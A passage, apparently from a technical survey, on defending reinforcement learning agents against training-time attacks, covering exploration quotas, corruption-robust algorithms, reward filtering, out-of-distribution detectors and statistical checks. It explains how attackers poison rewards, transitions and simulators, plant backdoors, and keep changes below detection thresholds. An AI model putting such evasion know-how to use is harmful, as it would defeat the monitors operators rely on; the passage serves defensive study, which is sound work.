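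KataGo's ordinary play has remained very strong. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in Seoul, but he received a two-stone handicap. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin won the deciding game by focusing on territory and avoiding aggressive fights. He said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two extra stones. The expert who used the cyclic attack had beaten an earlier KataGo bot while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

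## Defence by controlling exploration

KataGo's developers weakened the cyclic attack by choosing where some of the training games began. The same idea can protect other learners. If the learner or its operator decides where to gather experience, an attacker can't keep a state out of the training data. Several methods do this, and they stop different attacks. However, more visits to a state don't help if the attacker falsifies what the learner sees on each visit.

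### A floor under random exploration

The simplest measure is to keep the exploration rate ε at or above a fixed minimum. The learner then keeps trying every action, so it eventually recovers from an unlucky start or from an attack timed for when exploration is low.

A high floor also makes neglect harder. In the example with s0 and c, an attacker who allowed only 20 starts in s0 succeeded 98% of the time, because the learner went right on 5% of those starts and rarely made the four trips it needed. With ε = 0.5, the learner goes right on at least a quarter of its starts, and the attacker succeeds at most 23% of the time.

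A minimum exploration rate does much less to help the learner reach distant states. If the learner prefers the wrong one of two actions everywhere, ε = 0.5 gives it a one-in-four chance of making each correct move, so it makes ten correct moves in a row only about once in a million attempts.

### Start states and visit quotas

An operator can avoid the long walk by starting some episodes in the distant state. Suppose it reserves a quota of starts for s0, and possibly some for c as well. This table gives the attacker's chance of success, again with a 5% chance of going right on each start in s0:

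| Starts in s0 | No separate starts in c | Learner already knows the value of c |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 74% |
| 100 | 26% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 0.9% | 0.04% |

In a run of 1,000 episodes, reserving a fifth of the starts for s0 and a few early ones for c almost eliminates the attack. The operator should spread the s0 starts over the whole run and randomise the order. If they all came at the end, when the learner explores least, they would produce fewer trips to the right.

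A quota for each state-action pair is stricter because the operator also chooses the first action. In this example, four forced trips to the right are enough to make the learner prefer "right", so the attack fails. Equal quotas also shorten the guaranteed training time by maximizing μ_min, the share of steps that go to the least-visited pair.

Quotas can also prevent the divergence described earlier, in which an attacker interrupted episodes just before the learner pressed a button and discovered that it gave no reward. The operator would count only completed presses towards the quota and repeat any interrupted episode.

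However, equal quotas can do harm when states share an entry. In the aliasing example, action a gives a reward of +1 in x and −1 in y, and the robot encounters x 70% of the time in normal use, so the learned value should be 0.4. If the operator starts half the episodes in each state, the learned value is 0, the same as the alternative's. For merged states, the start distribution should match normal use, but neglected states need more visits than normal use would give them. An operator who doesn't know which states the learner merges can't be sure of satisfying both requirements.

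### Reweighting replayed experience

A learner with a replay buffer can correct the shares after the data has arrived. It multiplies the weight of each transition by the share its state should have, divided by the share it actually has. If an attacker has reduced x from 70% to 40% of the data in the aliasing example, each sample from x gets a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and each sample from y gets 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The learned value is then

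0.4 × 1.75 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.4

as it should be. But the learner can't tell x from y, so the weights have to come from someone who can, such as an operator with a log of start states. Reweighting is more practical for a neural network that distinguishes the states but fits the common ones better.

Reweighting can't replace missing data, and it makes rare samples very influential. Suppose a buffer of 10,000 transitions contains only one for a certain pair, and the learner gives all six pairs in the corridor equal weight. That transition then counts about 1,667 times as much as it would without reweighting, so an attacker who falsifies it controls a sixth of the total weight. The same problem occurs in bandits, where the learner chooses actions but there is no changing state. As *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) notes, the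 weight on an observed reward can reach 1/p if the learner picks that action with probability p. Capping the weights limits this risk but leaves some of the original bias in place.

### Bonuses for rarely visited pairs

Instead of relying on an operator, the learner can seek out neglected pairs itself by adding a bonus to their values. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, start from a standard bonus of roughly

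H × min{1, √(ln(SAHT/δ) / N)}

where N is the number of visits to the pair, δ the accepted probability of failure, and S, A, H and T the numbers of states, actions, steps per episode and steps in total. The bonus shrinks as N grows.

A simpler bonus of 1/√N shows the effect in s0. "Left" is worth 0.5, and the learner has tried it so often that its bonus is negligible. After one trip to the right, "right" has a value of 0 and a bonus of 1, so the learner keeps choosing it until the fourth trip raises its value above 0.5. With this bonus, the attack fails once the attacker allows four starts in s0.

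Exploration bonuses don't stop an attacker who alters actions. In the earlier example with three actions, "risky" is worth 0.8, "safe" 0.5 and "stop" 0, and the attacker replaces "risky" with "stop" whenever the learner picks it. After five swaps, the learner still estimates the value of "risky" as 0 and its bonus is 0.45, so the learner switches to "safe". The learner has recorded five tries of "risky", although the environment never carried out that action, and these false records reduce the bonus as quickly as accurate ones would.

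The attack also needs few swaps because the learner quickly abandons an action that seems bad. With the logarithm in the full formula, the learner retries "risky" less and less often, which helps to explain why LCB-H needed so few swaps against a Q-learner with bonuses. If the learner instead picked a random action on 10% of its visits, it would choose "risky" about once in 30 visits, and the attacker would have to make about 1,000 swaps over 30,000 visits.

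### Does more exploration make a learner safer?

That example supports the view that random exploration makes an attack harder. The teaching-dimension formula also supports it, since the number of steps grows with (1/(1−ε))^D because each random move may take the learner off the attacker's route.

An experiment in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) seems to show the opposite, because learners that explored little withstood attacks better. The learners used SARSA, the on-policy relative of Q-learning, on 50 random 20 × 20 grids with obstacles. The goals were 20 to 25 steps from the start and gave rewards of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 10% of the time. Whenever the learner reached a goal, the attacker reversed the sign of the reward with probability p.

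In the first set of tests, the attack began after 1,000 episodes, when the learner had already learned a route to a goal. Each learner explored at a fixed rate, with ε ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With p = 0.3, performance collapsed at every rate. Learners with low exploration then partly recovered, but the learner with no exploration and the softmax learners did not. When p was above 0.4, every policy failed.

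A second set of tests reduced the exploration rate ε steadily from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes. Even when the attack started in the first episode, these agents did almost as well as unattacked ones when p was below 0.3. At 0.3 and 0.4 their policies got worse as exploration fell, and from 0.5 upwards they failed throughout. The most robust schedule began with completely random behaviour, so the study doesn't show that less exploration is always safer.

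The learning rate helps to explain why a learner needs some exploration to recover. At p = 0.3, a goal that really pays 1 pays 0.4 on average, so going there is still worthwhile. But the experiment used a constant learning rate of 0.125. If the Q-value of the last step to the goal is 0.4, three false rewards in a row lower it to

−1 + 1.4 × 0.875³ ≈ −0.06

and the learner may start to avoid the goal. Without exploration it might never return to collect the accurate rewards that would correct the value. Majadas and colleagues also identify consecutive false rewards as the most damaging. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the number of false rewards needed to ruin the policies from more than 1,000 to fewer than 400, and attacking in every episode needed only about half as many as that.

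Too much exploration also hurts, because a learner that moves mostly at random reaches the goal less often and so receives fewer accurate rewards to correct its values. SARSA includes the learner's random moves in its Q-values, and the researchers measured performance while the learner was still exploring. Heavy exploration would therefore have lowered the scores even without an attack. The researchers didn't test Q-learning, which ignores random moves when it estimates future value.

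Both findings can hold because the attackers face different tasks. An attacker who has to lead the learner along a route loses time whenever the learner moves at random. The attacker in the grid experiment only waits at the goals, so random moves don't interfere with it. More exploration is therefore a reasonable defence against steering but a poor one against false rewards that the learner will receive anyway.

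### Learning when some episodes are corrupt

Lykouris and colleagues designed a method of exploration that tolerates false data without having to identify it. In a corrupted episode, the attacker may choose any start distribution, transition probabilities and rewards. The attacker knows the learner's policy for the episode, including the probabilities of any random choices, before deciding what to change. The other episodes follow the real environment. The learner doesn't know the number of corrupted episodes, C.

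An attacker can easily mislead a learner that relies on ordinary exploration bonuses by corrupting the first few episodes, when it does most of its exploring. A more cautious learner could choose at random among all the actions it hasn't yet ruled out. This works well when there is only one state, but very poorly over longer episodes. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices between two actions, the learner finds it about once in a million episodes. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the regret of this approach can grow exponentially with episode length.

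Their method, SUPERVISED.C, runs several learners side by side:

1. Each episode's data goes to one of the learners. Learner number ℓ receives an episode with a probability of at most about 1/2^ℓ, so higher-numbered learners have less data but also less corrupted data.
2. Each learner works out which actions could still be the best, and passes this list to the next lower-numbered learner, which may choose only from the list.
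3. During an episode, control sometimes moves from a lower-numbered learner to a higher-numbered one. The higher-numbered learner therefore gets to see the states that the lower-numbered one visits, and can correct its mistakes there.

Learner 7 receives an average of one episode in 2⁷ = 128, so if 100 episodes are corrupted, it receives fewer than one of them on average. It learns slowly, but it can stop the faster learners from discarding good actions on false evidence.

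The method also enlarges the bonuses. In simplified form, a learner adds C/N to its usual bonus to withstand C false samples. Suppose C = 50 in the example with "risky", and the attacker uses all 50 swaps at once. The value of "risky" is 0 after the 50th swap, but its bonus is still above 1, so the learner keeps trying it. The results are accurate from then on, and the average for "risky" rises above 0.5 after 134 tries in total. The larger bonuses slow learning even without an attack. The learner has to try "stop" about 74 times before it prefers "risky", compared with twice under the simple bonus of 1/√N.

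#### How the loss grows with corruption

Leaving out logarithms and powers of H, the method's regret is at most

(C+1) × (min{√(SAT), G} + AS(C+S))

where G is small if the best actions are much better than the others. C multiplies the ordinary learning cost, so even nine corrupted episodes could make it ten times as large.

Later work removed this multiplication. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) measures the size of the changes to rewards and transitions instead of counting episodes. It also covers a stronger attacker who, like one who swaps actions, sees each action before deciding what to change. The regret bound for this attacker is about √T + C², but the algorithm needs too much computation to be practical. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduces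 the bound to about √T + C. Its method runs algorithms that assume different amounts of corruption and compares their results, so the learner doesn't need to know C.

The next table compares the three bounds for a million episodes, each with a return between 0 and 1. It leaves out all other factors and treats each corrupted episode as one unit of corruption, so only the pattern is meaningful.

| Result | Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
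|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1+C)√T + C² | 11,100 | 111,000 | no guarantee |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | √T + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | no guarantee |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

No method can do fundamentally better than the last row in the worst case, because an attacker who controls C episodes can make the learner lose reward in all of them. These results apply to tabular problems. When states share features, Wei and colleagues show that simple extensions of standard algorithms can have a regret of about √(CT), which is 10,000 for C = 100. They can reduce the regret to about √T + C, but again only with an impractical amount of computation.

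#### What a regret bound leaves out

A learner with low regret can still have wrong Q-values. Wei and colleagues allow start states to be chosen in any way without counting this as corruption, so an attacker could let only 20 of a million episodes start in s0. If the learner goes left there, it adds 0.4 to its regret each time, or 8 in total, which is negligible beside a bound of 1,000. The learner can therefore satisfy the bound with the wrong value for "right". A test-time attacker could later exploit this error by bringing the learner to s0, so an operator who cares about that state still needs a quota for it.

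The bounds also become useless if an attacker interferes a little in every episode. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, point out that a large change at a single state, repeated in every episode, makes the existing bounds grow in proportion to training time. They study an attacker who controls the transitions at Λ fixed steps of each episode, such as a vulnerable router in a communication network. If the steps are consecutive, the regret over K episodes is at most about

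H √(K (SA)^(Λ+1))

With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and a million episodes, the bound is 4% of the largest possible loss for one vulnerable step and 25% for two. For three, it exceeds the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing. The limit applies to steps rather than places, so an attacker who waits in one cell may control many steps if the robot arrives there at different times.

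Schlisselberg and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed policy under the attack. A learner that does well by this standard has adapted to the attacker's transitions and may not have learned the correct values for the real environment. The bounds in the table are relative to the best policy in the uncorrupted environment.

### Filtering false rewards

Equal quotas give every state-action pair enough data, but plain Q-learning can still fail if a small share of the rewards is false. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, study a learner that receives a sample for every pair in every round. If an action's true reward is always 1 and the attacker replaces one reward in 100 with −199, the average reward the learner sees is −1. With larger false rewards, the attacker can push the Q-value arbitrarily far from its true value.

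Their remedy is to store all the rewards for each pair and update the Q-value with a *trimmed mean*. The learner uses half the stored rewards to calculate an upper and a lower cutoff, then averages the other half after replacing any reward outside the cutoffs with the nearer one. It also limits the result in case the estimate fails. If a share ε of the rewards is false (here ε has nothing to do with exploration), the error that remains after long training is on the order of

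r √ε / (1−γ)

where r is the largest genuine reward. With r = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 1 before constant factors, when the largest possible Q-value is 10. The size of the false rewards no longer matters.

In a real run, the learner doesn't receive a sample for every pair in every round. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, adapt the method to a learner that follows a single path. The bound on the remaining error now has μ_min in the denominator, so making the rarest pair ten times rarer makes this term ten times larger. An attacker who can steer the learner as well as falsify rewards might therefore do more damage. This isn't certain, because their lower limit on the error doesn't contain μ_min, so a better method or proof might remove it from the bound. If the genuine rewards are never random, as in the corridor, the learner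 can take the median of the rewards for each pair, which is exact as long as fewer than half of them are false.

The attacker in the 2025 paper can choose any false reward, but can insert it only at random times. A real attacker might concentrate its false rewards on one state-action pair. If it can falsify 1% of all rewards and a pair receives only 1% of visits, it can falsify every reward for that pair, and no filter will recover the true reward. With equal quotas for the corridor's six pairs, the same attacker could falsify at most 6% of any pair's rewards, so quotas and filters work better together.

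Neither version protects against altered transitions or swapped actions, because the filter processes only rewards and the learner still uses the next state without checking it.

### Practising the worst actions

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, use exploration to prepare a deep Q-network for false observations. They first examined how much corrupted data a learner can tolerate. Their analysis suggests that the learner can recover if the attacker interferes on fewer than half the steps, because accurate experience then outweighs false experience in the replay buffer.

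They tested this on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and began the attack after the agent had learned the task. The agent recovered quickly when the attacker altered 20% or 40% of observations, but not when it altered 80% or all of them. At the higher rates, performance briefly improved and then collapsed after about 50,000 steps, which is how long it took to overwrite the 50,000 transitions in the buffer. A large buffer can therefore delay the damage from an attack but not prevent it.

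In *adversarially guided exploration*, the learner favours exploratory actions with low Q-values, since these are the ones an attacker would most like to trigger. The chance of picking action a is proportional to

exp((max Q(s,·) − Q(s,a)) / τ)

where the temperature τ falls during training. With Q-values of 9 and 7.29 and τ = 1, the learner picks the worse action 85% of the time when it explores. It thus gets practice at recovering from its worst mistakes.

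An attacker trained against the resulting CartPole agent caused less loss and needed more false observations than one trained against an ordinary agent. The evidence comes from a single simple task. The method might also help against neglect, because a good action that the learner has rarely tried often has a low Q-value. In s0, for example, it would favour "right". But Behzadan and Hsu didn't test this, and the method can't bring the learner to a state that the attacker keeps out of reach. An attacker might even exploit the method by making one action look very bad, because the learner would then spend most of its exploration on that action.

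### What controlled exploration costs

All these measures use training time that the learner could have spent on the states it will meet most often. Setting a quota for every state is impossible in a large environment. Visiting each of backgammon's 10^20 states once would take more than 3,000 years at a billion visits per second. The operator has to set quotas for groups of states instead, which lets an attacker choose which members of each group the learner sees.

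Exploration can also be dangerous in the physical world. If a car makes ten decisions a second and ε never falls below 0.01, it makes a random choice at least once every ten seconds on average. A quota for every state-action pair is worse, because it would require a robot at the top of a staircase to drive over the edge a fixed number of times. Adversarially guided exploration would choose such actions by design. An operator can exclude actions known to be dangerous, but if an attacker then forces one, the learner has no experience of what follows.

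Training in a simulator avoids the physical danger, but whoever controls the simulator can change the outcome of each action while still meeting every quota exactly. The operator then needs to test the recorded transitions statistically as well as control where the learner goes.

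## Defence by checking visited states and transitions

An operator can look for signs of steering in three ways. *Visit counts* record how often each state or state-action pair came up in training. *Transition checks* compare how often each next state followed a given state and action with the expected frequency. *Out-of-distribution detection* runs after training and flags situations unlike those the agent trained on.

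| What the attacker does | Visit counts | Next-state frequencies | Out-of-distribution detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the learner away from a state | fall for that state | unchanged, but based on little data | alarm if the agent later reaches the state |
| Changes what follows an action | hard to interpret | change | no alarm if training included many of the altered outcomes |
| Lures a trained agent into an unfamiliar state | don't apply after training | may be unchanged | alarm |

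Altered transitions affect visit counts, but a defender can't identify the cause from the counts alone. In the risky-action example, raising the bad outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the visits to the bad state. The count would also triple if the learner took the risky action three times as often. A transition check distinguishes the two cases by dividing the visits to the bad state by the number of times the learner took the risky action.

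Checking transitions can't reveal that the agent rarely visited a state, because the few transitions recorded there are accurate. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) describes a similar problem after training, when methods that detect altered transitions fail to identify unfamiliar states.

Out-of-distribution detection helps when the agent has rarely visited a state. If the robot in the corridor visited cell 2 only once in training, the visit count shows that its Q-values there are unreliable. But detection will not flag a state that the robot visited 10,000 times under poisoned transitions, however wrong its Q-values are.

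### How much data the checks need

Suppose the operator knows that an event should happen with probability p₀ and wants to notice if the attacker has changed this to p₁. A test at 5% significance raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no attack. If it also has 80% power, it catches 80% of attacks of this size. By the normal approximation, it needs

n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁−p₀) ]²

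independent observations. To detect that an attacker has cut a state's share of visits from 0.7 to 0.4, the operator needs about 20 visits. Detecting a rise in the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.3 takes about 24 tries of the risky action, with an alarm if six or more go badly. The approximation is slightly optimistic, and the exact power is about 76% for the first test and 77% for the second.

These numbers are small, but a learner that takes the risky action on only 5% of its visits to the state needs about 480 visits to try it 24 times. An attacker who keeps the learner away from a state-action pair therefore also keeps the operator from checking that pair's transitions.

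#### Visits that are not independent

Successive states are usually correlated, because a robot that is in one part of a building now will probably still be there a moment later. If the correlation between one visit and the next is ρ, and there are only two kinds of state, then n visits carry about as much information as

n (1−ρ) / (1+ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, the 20 visits become 380. Transition checks avoid this problem if the records distinguish all the states, because in an MDP each try of the same action in the same state is a fresh draw.

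If the operator repeats the test as data comes in, the chance of a false alarm grows. It reaches about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, so a check that runs throughout training needs a stricter threshold.

#### Many pairs at once

An operator who tests 100 state-action pairs at the 5% level should expect five false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, each test must use a level of 0.05%, which raises the number of tries needed per pair from 24 to about 52. Even then, the true false-alarm rate per pair is about 0.15%, because the normal approximation is poor for such rare events.

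The stricter level only doubles the number of tries, so the rarest pair is the bigger obstacle. If it occurs once in 10,000 steps, collecting 52 tries takes about 520,000 steps.

#### A learner that improves

Visit counts also change because the learner improves. At first, the robot in the corridor moves at random from cell 3 and spends 25% of its steps in cell 2. Once it has learned to go right, with ε = 0.1, it spends 2.5% of its steps there. This drop looks like the effect of an attack that keeps the robot out of cell 2, even though nobody has interfered.

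The operator can avoid this confusion by checking start states, which don't depend on the learner's policy. It can also check later states by running the learner's current policy in a clean copy of the environment and comparing the two sets of visits. Next-state frequencies don't need to be corrected for the policy, which affects how often the learner takes an action but not how likely each next state is afterwards.

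### When the counter merges states

A check that uses the learner's own records can miss the aliasing attack completely. In the earlier example, x and y share an entry and the attacker lowers x's share of visits from 70% to 40%. Over 1,000 episodes, the counts are as follows:

| | Normal use | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to x | 700 | 400 |
| Visits to y | 300 | 600 |
| Visits to the shared entry | 1,000 | 1,000 |

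The learner stores only the last row, which doesn't change. More data won't help, because the count for the shared entry will match however long training lasts.

The operator may be able to detect the attack from the rewards. Action a gives +1 in x and −1 in y, so the share of its rewards that are +1 also falls from 70% to 40%. But the learner soon switches to action b, which gives 0 in both states. If it then tries a on 5% of its visits, the operator has to wait about 400 visits for 20 informative rewards. Even then, the operator can't tell from the rewards alone whether the attacker changed which states the learner visited or falsified the rewards.

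The reliable solution is to count states using something other than the learner's representation, such as a log of start positions or a camera above the robot. With neural networks too, a detector that takes the agent's internal features as input may be unable to distinguish situations that the agent confuses.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations after training

In a large environment, nearly every state is new, so the operator can't rely on looking up how often it has been visited. Detectors instead score how unusual each step is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some score the state alone, for example by estimating how dense the training data is near it. Others learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, then measure how far the prediction was from the actual next state.

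In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft with a deep Q-network. They introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through each run. For six of these faults, the table gives the type of detector that best separated faulty steps from clean ones, and the percentage of clean steps it would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones. A detector no better than chance would flag about 95% of clean steps.

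| Fault | Best type of detector | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Observations shift to a new range | density of states | 0.6% |
| Engine repeats an old action | density of states | 50.9% |
| Every movement is larger | transition model | 17.0% |
| Movements grow gradually | transition model | 48.7% |
| Observations arrive late | transition model | 84.6% |
| Movements change after one action only | transition model | 87.6% |

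The repeated engine action closely resembles action poisoning, because the log shows the action the agent chose. The larger movements resemble transition poisoning. The transition model flagged 17% of clean steps when the fault made movements 2.2 times as large as normal, but 70% when it made them only 15% larger than normal.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a larger study by the same researchers, tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. It treated each agent as a single observation because all episodes from one agent share its behaviour and the detectors fitted to that behaviour. The main comparison used four faults. At 95% detection, the best transition-based detector flagged 12.8% of clean steps, compared with 35% for a detector that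 scored only how unusual the state-action pair was. The average delay before the first alarm was 11 steps for the transition-based detector and 60 for the other.

Adding the state-action score to the transition score brought no improvement, but this doesn't show that an operator can ignore unfamiliar states, because all four faults corrupted the agent's observations or actions and so disturbed the recorded transitions. An attacker who leads an agent into unfamiliar states by legitimate moves may not disturb any transitions, and Mittag and colleagues say that transition models can't detect this.

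Simple detectors can work well. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about five percentage points higher than strong competitors, with roughly 600 times less computation.

#### False alarms

Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates would make a detector hard to use. Suppose an attacker interferes with one step in 100. A detector that catches 95% of those steps and flags 12.8% of clean ones will raise about 1,360 alarms in 10,000 steps, and only 95 of them will be real.

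A stricter threshold delays detection. In the spacecraft test, the transition model raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest in clean validation data. It took an average of 272 steps to detect the fault, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began. In the larger study, where the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of clean steps, the same type of model took 12.5 steps, although the faults were also different. The 5% threshold produces about 50 false alarms in a clean run of 1,000 steps.

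Averaging the score over several steps makes it more reliable but slower. For one detector in the larger study, averaging over 20 steps raised the chance of ranking a faulty step above a clean one from 93% to 97%, but also increased the delay from two steps to six.

A detector's scores can also change during a clean episode, just as visit counts change during training. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of clean runs as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a fault. They therefore compared each faulty run with a clean run at the same time step. Detection rates reported without this control may be too high.

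### Finding a trusted reference

Every check needs a standard of what is normal, and each source has its own weakness.

A clean simulator can supply as much data as the operator wants, even for rare state-action pairs, but no simulator matches the real world exactly. If a bad outcome happens 10% of the time in the simulator and 12% in reality, a test with about 1,900 real tries will probably raise an alarm even though nobody has attacked. The operator can allow for a margin of error, but an attacker can then make changes that stay within it.

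Logged data from before the suspected attack avoids this mismatch, but it covers only the pairs that someone visited. It also adds uncertainty, because the operator has to estimate the normal rate from the log. If that rate is 0.1, the operator needs about 62 tries in the log and another 62 in the new data, compared with 24 when the rate is known.

An operator may instead train a separate model of the transitions. The larger study trained each detector on 30 clean episodes, used another 20 to establish the normal score at each time step, and used a further 20 to set the threshold. These sets should be separate because a model fits its training data better than new data, so a threshold set on the training data would be too low.

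If the attacker controls the reference, poisoned training data can pass the check. For example, if a simulator always produces the bad outcome 30% of the time, training data from it will match a reference from the same simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that this is a realistic danger, with an attack that plants a backdoor through the simulator without changing any rewards. Partial control of the reference helps the attacker too. If half the log is poisoned, its rate of bad outcomes is 20%, and detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 137 tries even if the operator knows the log's rate exactly.

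The best protection is to get the reference from someone who had no part in supplying the training environment. A few real-world experiments may be enough, since trying the risky action 24 times on the real floor can expose a simulator that makes it fail three times as often. This won't work if the attacker also controls the sensors. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that false observations that fit perfectly with what the agent has recently seen are hard to detect without access to the true state.

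### Attackers who stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows the test can make smaller changes, but changes that are too small won't alter the learner's choice. In the risky-action example, the attacker has to raise the probability of the bad outcome above 0.25. Detecting a rise to 0.25 takes about 41 tries instead of 24, so making smaller changes helps the attacker only a little.

An attack is harder to detect when the two actions are closer in value. If the safe action were worth 0.78, the attacker could make the learner prefer it by raising the frequency of the bad outcome just above 0.11, and the operator would need more than 7,000 tries to notice. But the learner would lose only 0.02 each time it chose the safe action. When the attacker changes a single state-action pair, attacks that are hard to detect tend to do little damage.

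Small changes can add up when the attacker spreads them over many states. Suppose a route to a reward of 1 takes ten steps, each of which fails 1% of the time and ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, the route is worth 0.90, so the learner prefers it to a safe reward of 0.7. The attacker can reverse this choice by raising the failure rate at every step to 4%, which lowers the route's value to 0.66. An operator who tests one step at a time needs about 144 tries of that step to detect the change. Doing the same damage at a single step would mean raising that step's failure rate to 27%, which the operator could detect in five tries.

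The operator can respond by pooling the evidence. Combining all ten steps still takes about 144 tries in total, but the learner provides them in about 17 trips. A *CUSUM* test pools evidence over time in a similar way. It keeps a running total

g ← max(0, g + e − m − k)

where e is the latest deviation from the reference, m its normal average, and k a small allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. An alarm follows when g passes a threshold. Lasting small changes should eventually trigger it, unless the attacker keeps the average deviation below m + k. CUSUM was among the weakest detectors in both of the benchmarks above, and it didn't come first even for gradual drift.

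#### Tests against deliberate poisoning

Detectors do much worse against attackers who try to avoid them. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, studied agents that plan with a learned model of transitions, and poisoned some of the next states in the data used to update that model. Their detector combined CUSUM with a clean reference model. In one task it caught 40% of crude poisoning with a false-alarm rate of 6%, but it caught only 8% of the poisoning when the reference model's errors on the false next states stayed close to normal. In another task it caught 10% of this subtler poisoning with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is no better than guessing.

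Poisoning can also reduce coverage without leaving obvious outliers. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) made small changes to logged data so that rare sequences of behaviour looked like common ones. Altering 1% of the data cut the reward of agents trained on it by 83%, or by 90% if the attacker could use features from a trained agent. When 5% of the data was poisoned, an anomaly detector found about a quarter of the poisoned points, and only 8% of the points it flagged were poisoned.

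Deleting the rare sequences did less damage than disguising them as common ones. In logged data, deletion is the closest equivalent to an attacker who only prevents visits. Deletion should also be easier to notice than disguise if the operator knows how many sequences to expect, because disguising sequences leaves the total unchanged.

A check for impossible transitions would not catch Li and colleagues' attack, because the attack uses only next states that could really occur. The operator would have to compare how often each next state occurs with how often it would normally occur.

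The interference in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* generally becomes less frequent as the attack succeeds, as it does in attacks that do not interfere with target actions. An operator who checks only the last part of training may so find almost nothing wrong. Checks should cover the whole run, with separate tests for the early part.

#### Protection without an alarm

Careful poisoning may go unnoticed, so a designer can try to limit its effect instead. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds random noise during training and calculates a lower bound on the agent's expected reward for a given number of poisoned transitions or whole trajectories. The bound holds even if nobody detects the attack.

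This protection lowers the reward even when there is no attack. In a simulated running task, the average reward fell from 96.5 to 90.5 with the least noise and to 83.4 with the most. For the same guaranteed reward, the method tolerated about ten times as many poisoned transitions as poisoned trajectories. But a trajectory contains about 1,000 transitions, so the guarantee for trajectories covers far more poisoned data if the attacker concentrates it in a few trajectories.

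### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on which check failed. If visit counts show that the learner has neglected a state, but the state's transitions pass their check, the existing data is still useful. The operator can add to it with visit quotas, keeping any merged states in their normal proportions.

When a transition check fails, the data itself is suspect. Discarding only the transitions that look wrong can introduce a new error. If the operator removes every bad outcome of the risky action, the action's estimated value rises to 1, when the correct value is 0.8. A learner with a safe alternative worth 0.9 would then wrongly choose the risky action. Hu and colleagues found that repeatedly discarding the data that fitted the reference model worst made their attack more damaging. They suspect that the filter was removing clean transitions.

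A safer rule is to discard all the data for the affected state-action pair from the suspect period, regardless of the outcomes. That period starts before the alarm, because a test needs time to gather evidence. The operator then has to replace the discarded data, or the defence will leave the pair with too little data. An attacker could exploit this by altering a few transitions in a state so that the operator deletes the rest.

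Discarding data doesn't repair the Q-table, because earlier updates have spread the error to other states. The operator can restore a copy of the table saved before the attack and retrain it on clean data. This is usually quicker than continuing with the poisoned table, especially with a learning rate of 1/k. If no saved copy is clean, the learner has to start again. Operators therefore need to store the transitions and regular copies of the table or network.

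After deployment there may be no time to retrain. Mittag and colleagues suggest that an agent could hand over the decision or switch to a safe controller, but their experiments measure only detection. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, a detection delay of 11 steps is about a second, and one of 272 steps is nearly half a minute. Whether the fallback works depends on what the agent did before detection and on whether the safe controller can handle the resulting state.

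An alarm also indicates only that a situation is unusual. In Gleave and colleagues' robot games, motionless blockers seemed almost as unfamiliar to the runner as the successful attackers but hardly ever won. An agent that falls back whenever something looks strange would do so in many situations it could have handled. It would also give attackers a new way to control it. For example, if a delivery robot stops at every unfamiliar object, an attacker can choose where it stops by putting a strange object there.
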